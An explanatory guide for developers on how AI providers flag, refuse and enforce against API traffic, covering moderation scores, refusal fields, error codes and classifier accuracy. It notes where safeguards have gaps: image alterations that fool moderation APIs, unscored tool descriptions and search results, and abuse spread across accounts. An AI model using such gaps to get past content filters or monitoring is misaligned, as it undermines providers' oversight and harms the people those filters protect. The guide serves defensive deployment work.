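# How AI model providers tell application builders about classifier flags and enforcement

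## Who sees what when an application calls a hosted model

Most companies that build applications on large language models rent access to models that another company runs on its own machines. The application sends text to that company through an application programming interface (API) and receives the generated text back. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google or Amazon, is the provider, and the company that builds the application is the deployer. The people who use the application are its end users. They usually have no account with the provider, so their requests reach the provider under the deployer's account, which OpenAI and Anthropic call an organization.

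Providers forbid uses such as writing malware, designing weapons or defrauding people. They look for these uses with classifiers, which are models that score or label text, images or activity by policy category. A positive result is called a flag. Some flags stop a response immediately, while others only add to a count, and the deployer learns of those later by email, if at all.

The deployer is responsible for the traffic in either case. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (November 2026) applies to both developers and the end users of their products, and it makes the people who build an agent responsible for what the agent does through tools, browsers and connected systems. Similarly, customers of Bedrock, the hosted-model platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), are responsible for their end users' inputs as well as their own under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (November 2026).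 How well deployers can meet this responsibility depends a good deal on what the provider tells them.

### One request, there and back

A hypothetical company sells a research and coding agent. The agent is a program in which a language model searches the web, reads files, and writes and runs code, choosing each step based on the results of the last. The company has 20,000 users and one organization account with its provider. It sends 200,000 requests a day, an average of ten per user.

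One of those users asks the agent whether a web application depends on any library with a known security hole. The user has logged in, so the company's server can identify them. The server combines its standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use and the user's question into a prompt, then sends it to the provider under the company's API key. Nothing in that request distinguishes this user from the company's other users unless the company adds a user identifier, a stable pseudonymous string. The model responds with a call to its web search tool. The company's server runs the search, appends the results and sends everything back as a second request. The task might take a dozen requests before the user gets an answer, and the user typed only one sentence of the text they contain.

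The provider can check the text at several points on this path, starting with the input. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026) says that a refusal can arrive before the model produces any output, as an ordinary response with no content. Bedrock may also reject a request whose images appear to contain child sexual abuse material.

Other checks run while the model is writing. Many applications stream the text, showing it piece by piece as it arrives. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* (November 2026) describes classifiers that can stop a response partway, and Anthropic advises deployers to discard any text already received. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* (June 2026), OpenAI may hold back the stream for a user who is potentially violating its policies while it runs additional checks. If the checks fail, no text appears.

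Deployers can also check the finished output. OpenAI offers moderation scores, numbers from 0 to 1 for each harm category, which a deployer can request for both the input and the output. The scores do not block anything. OpenAI explained in November 2026 that the model still generates as usual, that scores for a streamed response come only after the full output is available, and that deployers should treat them as signals for their own policy.

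Input classifiers check more than what the user wrote. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* (October 2026), a help page about two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, says the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files. If the invented agent's search for library flaws returns a detailed exploit write-up, the next request will contain exploit code, and a classifier may stop it even though the user asked only a defensive question.

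### Checks on a request and monitoring of an account

The checks described so far each act on a single request and return their result within it. Providers also run a separate system that accumulates flags over time and can lead to action against an account. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation for the models it sells through Azure explains this distinction most clearly. Its "guardrails" run synchronously while the service processes each prompt, and they filter content against thresholds. Its abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour. When algorithms find signs of it, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review, usually by AI models and, where necessary, by its own employees. According to its July 2025 description, Microsoft informs the customer by email only after confirming a threshold of abusive behaviour.

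Other providers take a similar approach but count violations differently. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models into risk thresholds. An organization that repeatedly hits the high ones gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it ties warnings for API customers to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account". In November 2026, Google described a process for most of its models that starts with automated classifiers. If they detect suspicious activity, Google may log the customer's prompts for human review, its staff may contact the customer for clarification, and suspension can follow. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from that logging by default.

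The two systems can affect each other. OpenAI explained on a web page in June 2026 that a request could get an additional safety check because of its content, or because the account had recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's automated systems had identified as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks could run for a while on every request from the account to two GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A user who asks the invented agent for a sorting function might then wait longer because of other users' requests the day before. A shorter version of the page from late July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits this explanation. A deployer who reads only the newer version will not learn from it that a slow response may have nothing to do with the request.

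A provider can review past prompts and outputs only if it has stored them. Some deployers have zero data retention (ZDR), meaning the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* (November 2026), ZDR organizations face the same account-level thresholds as other organizations, plus blocks on individual requests. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that it has less to review afterwards and so has to act sooner.

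Because of this separation, receiving a response does not mean the request has passed abuse detection. Bedrock runs its abuse detection offline on retained traffic, after the responses have gone out. A deployer could receive normal responses for a month and still get a warning about them.

### Why a block is not a finding of violation

The opposite mistake, treating every block as proof that a user broke the rules, is probably more common. Anthropic states in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI says much the same about its additional-check notices, which come from automated systems and do not by themselves mean that OpenAI has determined that a violation occurred.

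Whether a request breaks a policy often depends on facts outside its text. Anthropic forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorization, but expressly permits the same work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. The code may be identical in both cases. A classifier's input may include the code but not the contract between a security firm and its client, so its result has to depend on how dangerous the content looks.

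Providers also make these classifiers broad on purpose. Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 as intentionally broad and warns users to expect a high rate of blocked requests, even in routine cybersecurity work. OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity systems, which may occasionally flag legitimate research or defence.

Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of where its classifiers make more mistakes. When a classifier stops a request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request in three categories: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and as of September 2026 Anthropic says it measures low volumes of false positives in these three categories. It does not charge for requests stopped this way in cybersecurity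 or in its catch-all category of general harms. This suggests that mistaken blocks are more frequent in those two categories, although Anthropic publishes no rates. That would be a problem for coding agents, because most of their harmless requests that get flagged are likely to be flagged under cybersecurity.

### What each party holds

The provider has the classifier results, including those it never reports, and often a store of recent prompts and outputs. It can also compare activity across customers. Anthropic's policy prohibits spreading malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection, a pattern no single deployer could recognise from its own logs.

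The deployer has most of the context that the provider lacks, including user accounts, payment details, records of the agent's tool calls and their results, and knowledge of what the application is for. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* (August 2026) encourages deployers to gather more. It recommends that users register and log in, suggests a credit card or identity card to reduce risk further, and calls for a human-monitored channel for users to report problems. The end user has the least information. They see what the deployer chooses to show them and may never learn that a classifier was involved.

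An example with invented numbers shows how much the division matters. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand of the agent's harmless requests, or about 200 a day. One user also sends 40 requests a day for working attack code, and the classifier catches them all. The provider now counts about 240 flags a day against one organization. If the company sends no user identifiers, the provider has little to distinguish the one abuser from a customer base that does a lot of security work. The company could spot the abuser at once by sorting the flags by user, because 40 would belong to one account and the rest would be spread over many. But it can sort only the flags it receives. Random samples of its traffic would hardly ever include the abuser's requests, which make up 0.02% of the total.

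User identifiers are the main way to bridge this gap. OpenAI says they let it give a deployer's team "more actionable feedback" when it detects violations, but doesn't specify what the feedback contains. Anthropic leaves more of the work to the deployer. In June 2026 it recommended an internal human review system, fed by a moderation tool, so that deployers could restrict or remove users with high violation rates.

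A cloud platform that sells another company's model brings in one more party, the model's developer, and the platforms differ in how much they let it see:

- Microsoft does not make Azure customers' prompts and outputs available to OpenAI.
- Google logs all prompts and responses for the partner models it designates "Advanced AI", among them Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, and both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logs.
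- AWS keeps retained traffic to itself. In the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, however, it reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers.

On Bedrock, then, a model's developer might learn that flags are accumulating without having seen a single prompt.

### The channels back to the deployer

Six kinds of signal can reach the deployer. The table describes them as the providers documented them in 2026. "None described" means the documentation mentions no such detail, though a particular notice might include it.

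| Channel | Unit | When it arrives | Category | Request | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation score | One input or output | With the response, if the deployer asked for it | Yes, a score for each | Yes | No |
| Refusal field | One request | Before any output or partway through | Usually; can be empty | Yes | No |
| Error code | One request, or all requests after a loss of access | In place of a response or during a stream | A broad area at most | Only if the failed request is also the flagged one | No |
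| User-level block | One user identifier | On later requests with that identifier | A broad area at most | None described | Yes, by the deployer's own pseudonymous string |
| Warning email | The organization | After repeated flags | A reason or policy | None described | None described |
| Suspension notice | The organization | When access stops | A reason | None described | None described |

Application builders generally get less detail about the more serious enforcement actions. When a single request is refused, the builder can tell which request it was and usually gets a category. An email warning that all 20,000 users could lose access gives a reason, as OpenAI described its account notices in November 2026, but the documentation doesn't promise to include an example of the offending traffic or identify the user behind it. Microsoft has offered a partial exception. In July 2025, it said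 its risk and safety monitoring included a list of potentially abusive users, which it compiled from the user information that customers sent with their requests.

The channels also deliver information to different places. Scores, refusal fields and error codes go to the deployer's software, where an engineer will find them only if someone has written code to record them. Emails go to an inbox. AWS sends its requests for information to the address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. A company whose account still lists a departed founder's address could therefore lose access because nobody read the request.

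## Reading moderation scores

Moderation scores are the only signal in the table above that a deployer can request at will. The other five arrive after the provider has acted on a request, a user or an account. A score rates a piece of text or an image, and deployers can build their own rules on it before anything has gone wrong. The main limit of these scores is that the rated categories cover only part of what providers forbid, so a deployer whose traffic always gets low scores can still receive a warning email.

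### Getting scores from OpenAI

OpenAI offers two ways to get moderation scores. The first is a moderation endpoint, a separate address in its API that returns scores without generating text. As of November 2026, it is free to use. It classifies text and images but not audio.

The second route puts the scores in the same response as the generated text. OpenAI added it on 4 June 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026) and *Release Notes* (2026). It works in the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, the company's two main interfaces for text generation. The deployer adds a `moderation` object to the request and names the scoring model, `omni-moderation-latest`. The response then includes one result for the input and another for the output. If the deployer asks Chat Completions for several alternative answers, each answer gets its own output result.

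The two routes differ most in what a deployer can do about a bad input. With the standalone endpoint, the server can score a user's message and drop it before it reaches the generating model. With inline scores, the model has already processed the message by the time the score arrives. In *New feature*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer objected that inline scores protect deployers from showing bad outputs but don't protect them from OpenAI. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, recommended the standalone endpoint for screening before generation. The research and coding agent from the previous section could reasonably use the standalone endpoint for each new user message, which adds a round trip, and inline scores for everything the agent adds afterwards.

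### What a result contains

Each result has three main fields. `flagged` is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful. `categories` gives a true or false value for each of 13 harm categories, and `category_scores` gives the score for each. OpenAI suggests using `flagged` for a first decision and the other two for logging, routing and human review.

Suppose a user of the agent pastes in an abusive customer email and asks for a polite reply. The input result might have `flagged` set to true, with scores of 0.81 for harassment, 0.12 for threatening harassment and near zero for the other categories (these values are invented). Software that reads only `flagged` would treat this user as an abuser, but reading the categories as well would let it log the result and carry on.

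The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. It doesn't measure how bad the content is, although some categories separate out worse cases, such as graphic violence. It also isn't a probability in the ordinary sense. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, an older thread on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, includes that warning and refers readers to OpenAI for it. A deployer can't assume that 80% of messages scoring 0.8 are harmful, and has to check a sample of its own traffic to find the actual share.

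Several details can mislead software that reads these fields:

- **Images.** Seven of the 13 categories, including both "illicit" categories and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in all seven. A screenshot of a page on how to commit a crime would therefore score 0 for illicit content because nothing checked it. The field `category_applied_input_types` lists which kinds of input each score applies to.
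- **Refusals.** A model's refusal can trigger an output flag if it discusses the harmful subject. A flagged output may be the model behaving well.
- **Failures.** If a moderation step can't finish, an error object takes the place of the scores. This can happen to the input result, the output result or both.

A failed moderation check is easy to miss in testing. In JavaScript, reading `flagged` from an object that lacks it returns `undefined`, which a simple if-statement treats as false, so a failed check looks the same as a clean one. OpenAI's sample code avoids this by checking the result's type and raising an exception. A production system needs to record at least three states (flagged, not flagged and not scored) and have a rule for whether users may receive unscored outputs.

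When a response is streamed, the scores come only at the end, so the user may have read most of the output before they arrive. A deployer that wants to act on output scores before anyone reads the text has to hold the text back, which removes the speed benefit of streaming. Many will probably stream anyway and use the scores for logging and later action.

When an agent uses tools, inline moderation covers the arguments the model passes to a tool and the results the tool returns, if they appear in the conversation. A high input score may therefore come from a web page the agent fetched. Inline moderation doesn't cover tool names, tool descriptions or parameter schemas. An agent that connects to outside tool servers may load descriptions written by strangers, and harmful text in them would not affect the score.

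### Azure's severity levels

Microsoft returns ratings from the guardrails it runs on Azure's hosted models. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each annotation gives a severity level of safe, low, medium or high and shows whether the filter blocked the content. The prompt and each answer have separate annotations. In June 2026, Microsoft also documented yes-or-no detectors, including one for attempts to override the model's instructions and one for text that matches protected material.

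An Azure severity level indicates how bad the content appears to be but not how sure the classifier is, so there is no sound way to convert an OpenAI confidence score of 0.8 into an Azure level. Microsoft defines the levels with written descriptions and examples. In the violence category, safe content includes everyday slang such as telling someone they are "the bomb". Low covers fiction that depicts violence without glorifying it, medium covers instructions for a violent act against an individual, and high covers terrorist propaganda.

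In Microsoft's sample configuration, the filter blocks medium- and high-severity content and lets low-severity content through. The annotations on passed content are useful to a deployer looking for patterns because they record mild material that the filter did not block.

Deployers who change the threshold should test whether the filter becomes stricter or looser, because Microsoft's labels for the settings contradict its descriptions. Microsoft says "Low" flags content at low severity and above, which would make it the stricter setting, but labels it the least restrictive. It says "High" flags only the most severe content, but labels it the most restrictive. An engineer who relied on the labels alone could loosen a filter while trying to tighten it.

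Azure's coverage of agents is limited. In the Chat Completions format, the four harm categories apply to the latest user message. When the invented agent's server appends search results and sends its second request, the latest user message is still the original question, so the search results don't seem to be rated for harm. Microsoft can also scan tool calls and tool responses, but in June 2026 this feature was in preview, and only for agents built in its Foundry Agent Service. A company that runs its own agent program and only calls the model doesn't get it. Agents inside the service can't use the annotate-only mode, so every detection there also triggers a block.

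### Google's safety ratings

Google measures both probability and severity, but doesn't return both everywhere. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* (October 2026) describes a rating that gives a harm category, a probability level from negligible to high, and whether that category caused a block. Customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud service, Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), also get a severity level and a number from 0 to 1 for each quantity. An example response in Google's *Safety and content filters* (July 2026) shows why the distinction is useful. The text has a probability score of about 0.95 for dangerous content but a severity score of only 0.43.

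A threshold with the same name can block different content on Google's Agent Platform than on its Gemini API for developers. Agent Platform's default method blocks content when either the probability or the severity reaches the threshold, while the Gemini API uses only probability. Google's *Safety settings* shows how the two measures can differ with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability even though a reader might find the second more severe.

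For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, and Google returns no rating for a category whose filter is off, so a deployer that changes no settings gets no ratings. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting turns off blocking but keeps the ratings. Google recommends it for deployers who do their own moderation, although in July 2026 it was restricted on Agent Platform and unavailable to some customers. The Interactions API, another interface to Gemini, didn't list `BLOCK_NONE` among its thresholds in October. According to its documentation, it returns an error with a short reason code when content is blocked.

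| | OpenAI scores (November 2026) | Azure annotations (June 2026) | Gemini ratings on Agent Platform (July to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Confidence, 0 to 1 | Severity, four levels | Probability and severity, each as a level and a number |
| Harm categories | 13 | Four, plus separate detectors | Four main ones |
| If the deployer sets nothing | No scores | Annotations returned | No ratings for Gemini 2.5 and later |
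| Effect on the response | None | Blocks above a threshold | Blocks only if the deployer sets a threshold |

### Why a clean score is not a clean record

OpenAI's 13 categories cover harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None specifically covers cyber or biological misuse. The closest is "illicit", which OpenAI defines as advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, with "how to shoplift" as its example. A request for help breaking into a neighbour's computer might well score high in that category, but a request to finish a function that happens to be part of an exploit looks like ordinary programming, and it's hard to see which category would cover it.

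Azure's four harm categories and Google's main ones also have this gap. Google says all Gemini models have built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, but deployers can't configure these protections, and the ratings have no cyberattack category.

These omissions matter because OpenAI runs its additional safety checks on cybersecurity and biology. The abuser in the earlier example, who asks for working attack code, could trigger the provider's classifier every time and still have unremarkable moderation scores. Since 3 September 2026, OpenAI has also checked the work of agents running on GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment. OpenAI says these checks can trigger alerts or stop a conversation. No moderation category corresponds to them.

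OpenAI's moderation guide doesn't explain how the scores relate to the classifiers behind its warnings and suspensions. Both the guide and the apparent staff reply in *New feature* present the scores as an aid to the deployer's own policy. The developer who started that argument went further and claimed that organizations lose access over things the scores don't cover, such as cyber research, biology, disinformation campaigns and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He offered no evidence of particular bans, but his claim fits the category list, which has no entry for any of the four.

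Providers run classifiers on inputs as well as outputs, so deployers shouldn't count on another participant's guess in the thread that only a model's outputs can lead to a ban. His suggestion to log every moderation result with a request ID and the user who sent the message was better. If the provider later takes action, the deployer can show what it checked and when, though he conceded that this might not get the ban lifted.

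A deployer that needs to detect attack code will have to build or buy a classifier for it. One developer in the thread reported good results from asking an ordinary model to classify images in a fixed format. But another developer pointed out that this sends the worst content to a general-purpose model under the deployer's own account.

Loosening a filter changes what a deployer's users receive but not the rules the deployer must follow. Google at least makes this explicit by telling deployers who choose looser settings to make sure that their applications still comply with its Prohibited Use Policy.

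### How accurate the classifiers are

The documentation for the three services gives no error rates, so a deployer has to look to the few outside tests. *RealHarm* (2025) is probably the most relevant to companies that build on language models, because it tests moderation systems on a collection of failures from real applications. OpenAI's moderation API, Azure AI Content Safety and Perspective API (a comment-rating tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw) flagged few of the safe conversations but caught only 10% to 50% of the unsafe ones.

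In the same test, specialised safety models such as LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma reached only moderate detection and produced substantially more false positives than the commercial APIs. LLM Guard, which combines several models and hand-written rules, detected more but also had a relatively high false positive rate.

I would not carry the 10% to 50% range straight over to a deployer's traffic.

Published failures are likely to be harder to detect than everyday abuse, and some may involve harms that no moderation category covers. The test also dates from April 2025, and OpenAI continuously upgrades its model. Even so, the result is enough reason to check the detection rate before assuming it is 90%.

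Images add a further weakness, because users can alter them. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports a large audit of OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. The audit used simple image transformations that were not specific to any model and required no access to the models' internals. The paper concludes that deployers should not treat commercial moderation APIs as standalone security boundaries. Because a user who wants to get past a filter can try different alterations, average accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to how the filter performs against that user.

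*Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared how five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, moderate hate speech, and found that they let some hateful content through and flagged some harmless content. It also noted that earlier audits had concentrated on Perspective and OpenAI and paid little attention to the other cloud services.

Evidence is even thinner outside English. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories on eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. *SITO* (2026), a commissioned test of a child-safety and fraud detector from Tuteliq, a smaller vendor, used six synthetic test sets and included Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. Before the test, Tuteliq's published figures described a different version of the model, and Tuteliq had not measured how often the model flagged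 harmless text. Deployers need that rate more than any other figure, as a short calculation shows.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In this example, 0.1% of the invented company's 200,000 daily requests are harmful, and the classifier detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. All three rates are illustrative assumptions and do not come from any provider.

The classifier flags 180 of the 200 harmful requests each day and misses 20. It also flags 999 of the 199,800 harmless ones. Only 180 of the 1,179 flags the company receives, about 15%, are correct. A classifier that seems accurate produces mostly false alarms here because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one.

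The share of flags that are correct is *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*), where *h* is the harmful share of traffic, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. The table varies *d* and *f* and keeps *h* at 0.1%.

| Assumed detection | Assumed false positives | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 999 | 15% |
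| 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 999 | 2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 180 | 200 | 47% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 120 | 200 | 38% |

The second and third rows use the top and bottom of the detection range in *RealHarm*. The last row shows how a stricter threshold might miss 80 harmful requests a day instead of 20, but make flags correct more than twice as often. For half the flags to be correct at 90% detection, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, slightly below the share of requests that are harmful.

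Automatically blocking every flagged request would therefore stop 999 harmless requests a day under the first set of assumptions. If each came from a different user, about 5% of the company's 20,000 users would have a request blocked each day. Reviewing every flag by hand, at a minute each, would take nearly 20 hours a day. A more practical policy would automatically block only requests with very high scores in the worst categories, send those with mid-range scores to reviewers and log the rest. Counting flags per user also helps, as in the earlier example.

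Agents can inflate flag counts. If a flagged passage stays in the conversation, the agent may send it again with each of the next ten requests and collect ten more flags for the same text. This would look like persistent abuse to a reviewer. The company can avoid this by grouping flags by task before counting them.

### When the scale moves

Any threshold depends on the model that produces the scores. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that policies based on `category_scores` may need recalibration. Suppose an application builder flags harassment scores above 0.7, and an upgrade raises the scores of ordinary angry emails from 0.65 to 0.75. Harassment flags would jump even though users' behavior hadn't changed, and the builder might mistake the jump for a rise in abuse.

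To catch this, the company can keep a fixed set of its own requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless and rescore it regularly. The standalone endpoint is free, so the main costs are labelling and safe storage. The set has to be fairly large. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, 1,000 harmless requests would produce only about five false flags, too few to tell a real change from chance, while 10,000 would produce about 50.

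On Agent Platform, by contrast, Google doesn't update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, but it may change the filter in a later version. A deployer can therefore expect its thresholds to hold until it switches models, and should rerun its labelled set before switching.

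## Recognising blocks, refusals and safety errors in API responses

Moderation scores don't change a response, and deployers get them only if they request them. When a provider stops a request, however, it has to replace the answer with something else, and providers differ a lot in what they return. Anthropic sends a successful response with a field that marks it as a refusal, while OpenAI mostly sends errors. Software that doesn't check for these signals may treat them as an empty answer, a slow server or a bug in the deployer's own code.

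### Refusals at Anthropic

When a safety classifier stops a request to one of Anthropic's recent models, the API still returns HTTP 200, the status code for success, and reports the refusal in the `stop_reason` field. As of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for this field. `end_turn` means the model finished naturally, `tool_use` means it needs the deployer's software to run a tool, and `refusal` means it declined. The other four cover length limits, custom stopping points and paused turns.

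A refusal also comes with a `stop_details` object, which is null for every other stop reason. Its `category` field names a policy area, such as `cyber`, and its `explanation` field holds a sentence for people to read. Anthropic doesn't promise that the wording will stay the same, so software should display the sentence but not parse it.

Code that never checks `stop_reason` will probably find no text and continue with an empty string. In the hypothetical research and coding agent, the user might see a blank reply, or the agent might treat the step as finished and report success.

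Checking for empty replies isn't a reliable way to detect refusals, because Claude sometimes returns an empty response with `end_turn`, typically after a tool result, when the model treats its turn as complete. Anthropic attributes this to how the deployer arranges its messages, so a deployer that counted every empty reply as a refusal would log formatting mistakes as abuse. Anthropic advises identifying refusals by testing whether `stop_reason` or the `type` field inside `stop_details` equals `refusal`, and ignoring the content and category.

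Ordinary error monitoring misses these refusals because they aren't errors. The invented agent in the earlier example collected about 240 flags a day. If each flag had led to a refusal, a dashboard of failed requests would have shown none of them. Even counting refusals as failures would have given a rate of 0.12%, too low to trigger an alarm set at 1%. Anthropic recommends recording each refusal as its own event.

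In a streamed response, `stop_reason` is null at first and gets its value in a `message_delta` event when the stream ends. Anthropic puts `stop_details` in the same event. A program that stops reading the stream as soon as it has enough text receives neither. The deployer also has to remove or rephrase the refused turn before continuing the conversation, because leaving it in place leads to more refusals.

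Detection works differently in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent on its own servers. When a turn is refused, it ends and the session goes idle. The stop reason can still be `end_turn`, and `stop_details` can be null. Anthropic tells deployers to treat the turn as refused if either field indicates a refusal. Its documentation doesn't rule out both fields failing to do so on the same turn, which would make the refusal look like a normal finish.

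Detecting refusals is easier for deployers that run agents themselves with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents. According to Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, they can do so directly from the result message.

### Who or what declined

Anthropic documents two other ways for a request to fail, and neither sets `stop_reason` to `refusal`.

Anthropic's API returns a validation error, HTTP 400 (bad request), if the input fails its validation or copyright checks. It returns the same code for many programming mistakes, such as leaving out the result of a tool call. An engineer who sees a 400 therefore has to read the error message before deciding whether to fix the code or look at what the user sent.

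In the other case, the model itself declines in ordinary text. Suppose a user asks the invented agent for an email that impersonates a bank, and Claude replies that it won't write one but can explain how to spot such emails. No field marks this as a refusal, so the log shows a successful request with a normal answer. To find these cases, a deployer has to search its outputs for typical refusal phrases or run a classifier over them. A count of classifier refusals leaves these cases out, so it understates how often users ask for forbidden things, perhaps by a lot.

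The `refusal` stop reason may not always separate classifier refusals from those written by the model. The 13 May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation describes a plan to extend it to all types of refusal. The November version describes this consolidation as continuing. If model-written refusals get the same stop reason, deployers will find them more easily but may no longer know from that field whether a classifier was involved.

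### The five categories

As of November 2026, `category` can take five values. The examples in the last column are invented, except the one for `reasoning_extraction`, which Anthropic gives as a common cause.

| Category | What the request might do | A harmless request that might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | Asking how a known flaw in a library works |
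| `bio` | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Summarising a virology paper |
| `frontier_llm` | Help develop competing AI models | Debugging a script that trains a small language model |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Make the model write out its internal reasoning | Asking for a "reasoning" field in every JSON answer |
| `general_harms` | Fall under another area of the usage policy | Asking how extremist groups recruit |

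Two of these categories mainly protect Anthropic's business rather than the public. One restricts help with competing models, under Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic introduced the other, `reasoning_extraction`, to enforce its terms against reverse engineering its models or duplicating their outputs, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. A user who triggers either refusal may have done nothing abusive.

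The user may not have written the text that caused the refusal. Anthropic says the request for reasoning can be in a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), a tool description or a skill (a packaged set of instructions for an agent). If an engineer at the invented company added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to write its private notes before each answer, and classifiers then refused 5% of all requests, refusals would rise from about 240 a day to more than 10,000. They would be spread across the whole customer base, and someone watching only the total might suspect an attack. Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for this category and tells deployers to change the prompt.

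It makes sense to send refusals in these two categories to engineers first and the others to whoever investigates abuse. But a user who repeatedly asks for Claude's full reasoning in their own messages may be collecting data to train another model. If most of the refusals come from one account, the company should probably look at that account as well as the prompt.

When a refusal doesn't map to a named category, `category` and `explanation` are both null. Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent value, so waiting or asking for the response again won't fill it in. It's unclear when this should happen, because `general_harms` already covers usage-policy areas outside the other four categories and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

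### How the refusal field gained its details

Deployers got much less information a year earlier. Anthropic introduced the `refusal` stop reason with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Its migration guide for those models described the stop reason as applying to content that the model "declines to generate" for safety reasons, without mentioning a separate classifier.

In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a refusal as a `stop_reason` with no further message, and left deployers to write their own text for the user. It also provided a test string that made the API refuse, so deployers could test how their application handled refusals without writing a harmful prompt. The November 2026 version of the page doesn't include the string.

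Deployers could sometimes guess the subject of a refusal from which model returned it. Anthropic published a help page on the filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were meant to prevent extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A refusal from that model was therefore probably about one of those subjects, but the response didn't confirm it.

The fields existed before Anthropic publicly documented them. In April 2026, the reference for Anthropic's Ruby library described an object with a category and an explanation, either of which could be null. On 13 May, the main documentation still described refusals without these fields. On 28 May, the release notes announced that `stop_details` was publicly documented, with `cyber`, `bio` and null as the possible categories.

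Anthropic soon added more categories. According to the release notes, it added `reasoning_extraction` on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Docs* (2026), a third-party log of documentation changes, recorded a new guide to refusals that month. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), an outside summary from around 11 June, lists four categories, including `frontier_llm` but not `general_harms`. Anthropic must have added `general_harms`, the fifth category, between then and November.

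These changes make long-term comparisons unreliable. Some refusals that came back as null in June might have come back as `general_harms` in November, so a chart could show one category falling and the other rising even if users' behaviour hadn't changed. Deployers should store the category exactly as received, along with the date and the model. Their code also needs to accept unknown categories, or it could crash when a new one is added.

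### OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error

OpenAI's most specific safety signal is the error code `cyber_policy`. It is part of the safeguards on API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities. The code can mean two things.

When suspicious traffic from an organization without zero data retention passes a threshold, OpenAI temporarily withdraws access and returns the error. The request that gets the error may be harmless, because earlier traffic triggered the loss of access. That loss may affect one user or all of them, depending on how the deployer identifies its users.

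OpenAI also blocks individual requests from ZDR organizations, so it may return `cyber_policy` because it classified a request as potentially suspicious. These deployers can't tell from the code alone whether OpenAI flagged the request or limited their access.

A ZDR deployer can get some idea of whether an error came from a request's content or from a loss of access by sending a plainly harmless request to the same model with the same user identifier. If that request succeeds, the error was probably about the content of the earlier one. If it fails with the same code, the deployer has most likely lost access, at least for that user.

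Suppose the library question from the first section goes to one of these models instead of Claude. With ZDR, the company might get a `cyber_policy` error on the request that contains the exploit write-up. Without ZDR, OpenAI might answer the request normally and count it towards a threshold. That would be better for the user, but the company would see no errors in its log until enough of these requests had accumulated. A lack of errors is therefore weaker evidence of clean traffic for a deployer without ZDR.

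### Errors that arrive mid-stream

A `cyber_policy` error can also arrive as an event partway through a streamed response, when the user may already have read some of the text. The deployer's software needs a way to withdraw that text or mark it as incomplete, and it needs to save the error before closing the connection.

*Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's developer forum, describes several events that can end a stream. `response.completed` marks a successful response. `response.incomplete` means generation stopped early and gives a reason, which may be a token limit or a content filter. `response.failed` carries an error code and a message, and a plain `error` event reports a problem with the stream or connection. Code that treats every ending except `response.completed` as a network failure would not distinguish a content filter from a dropped connection.

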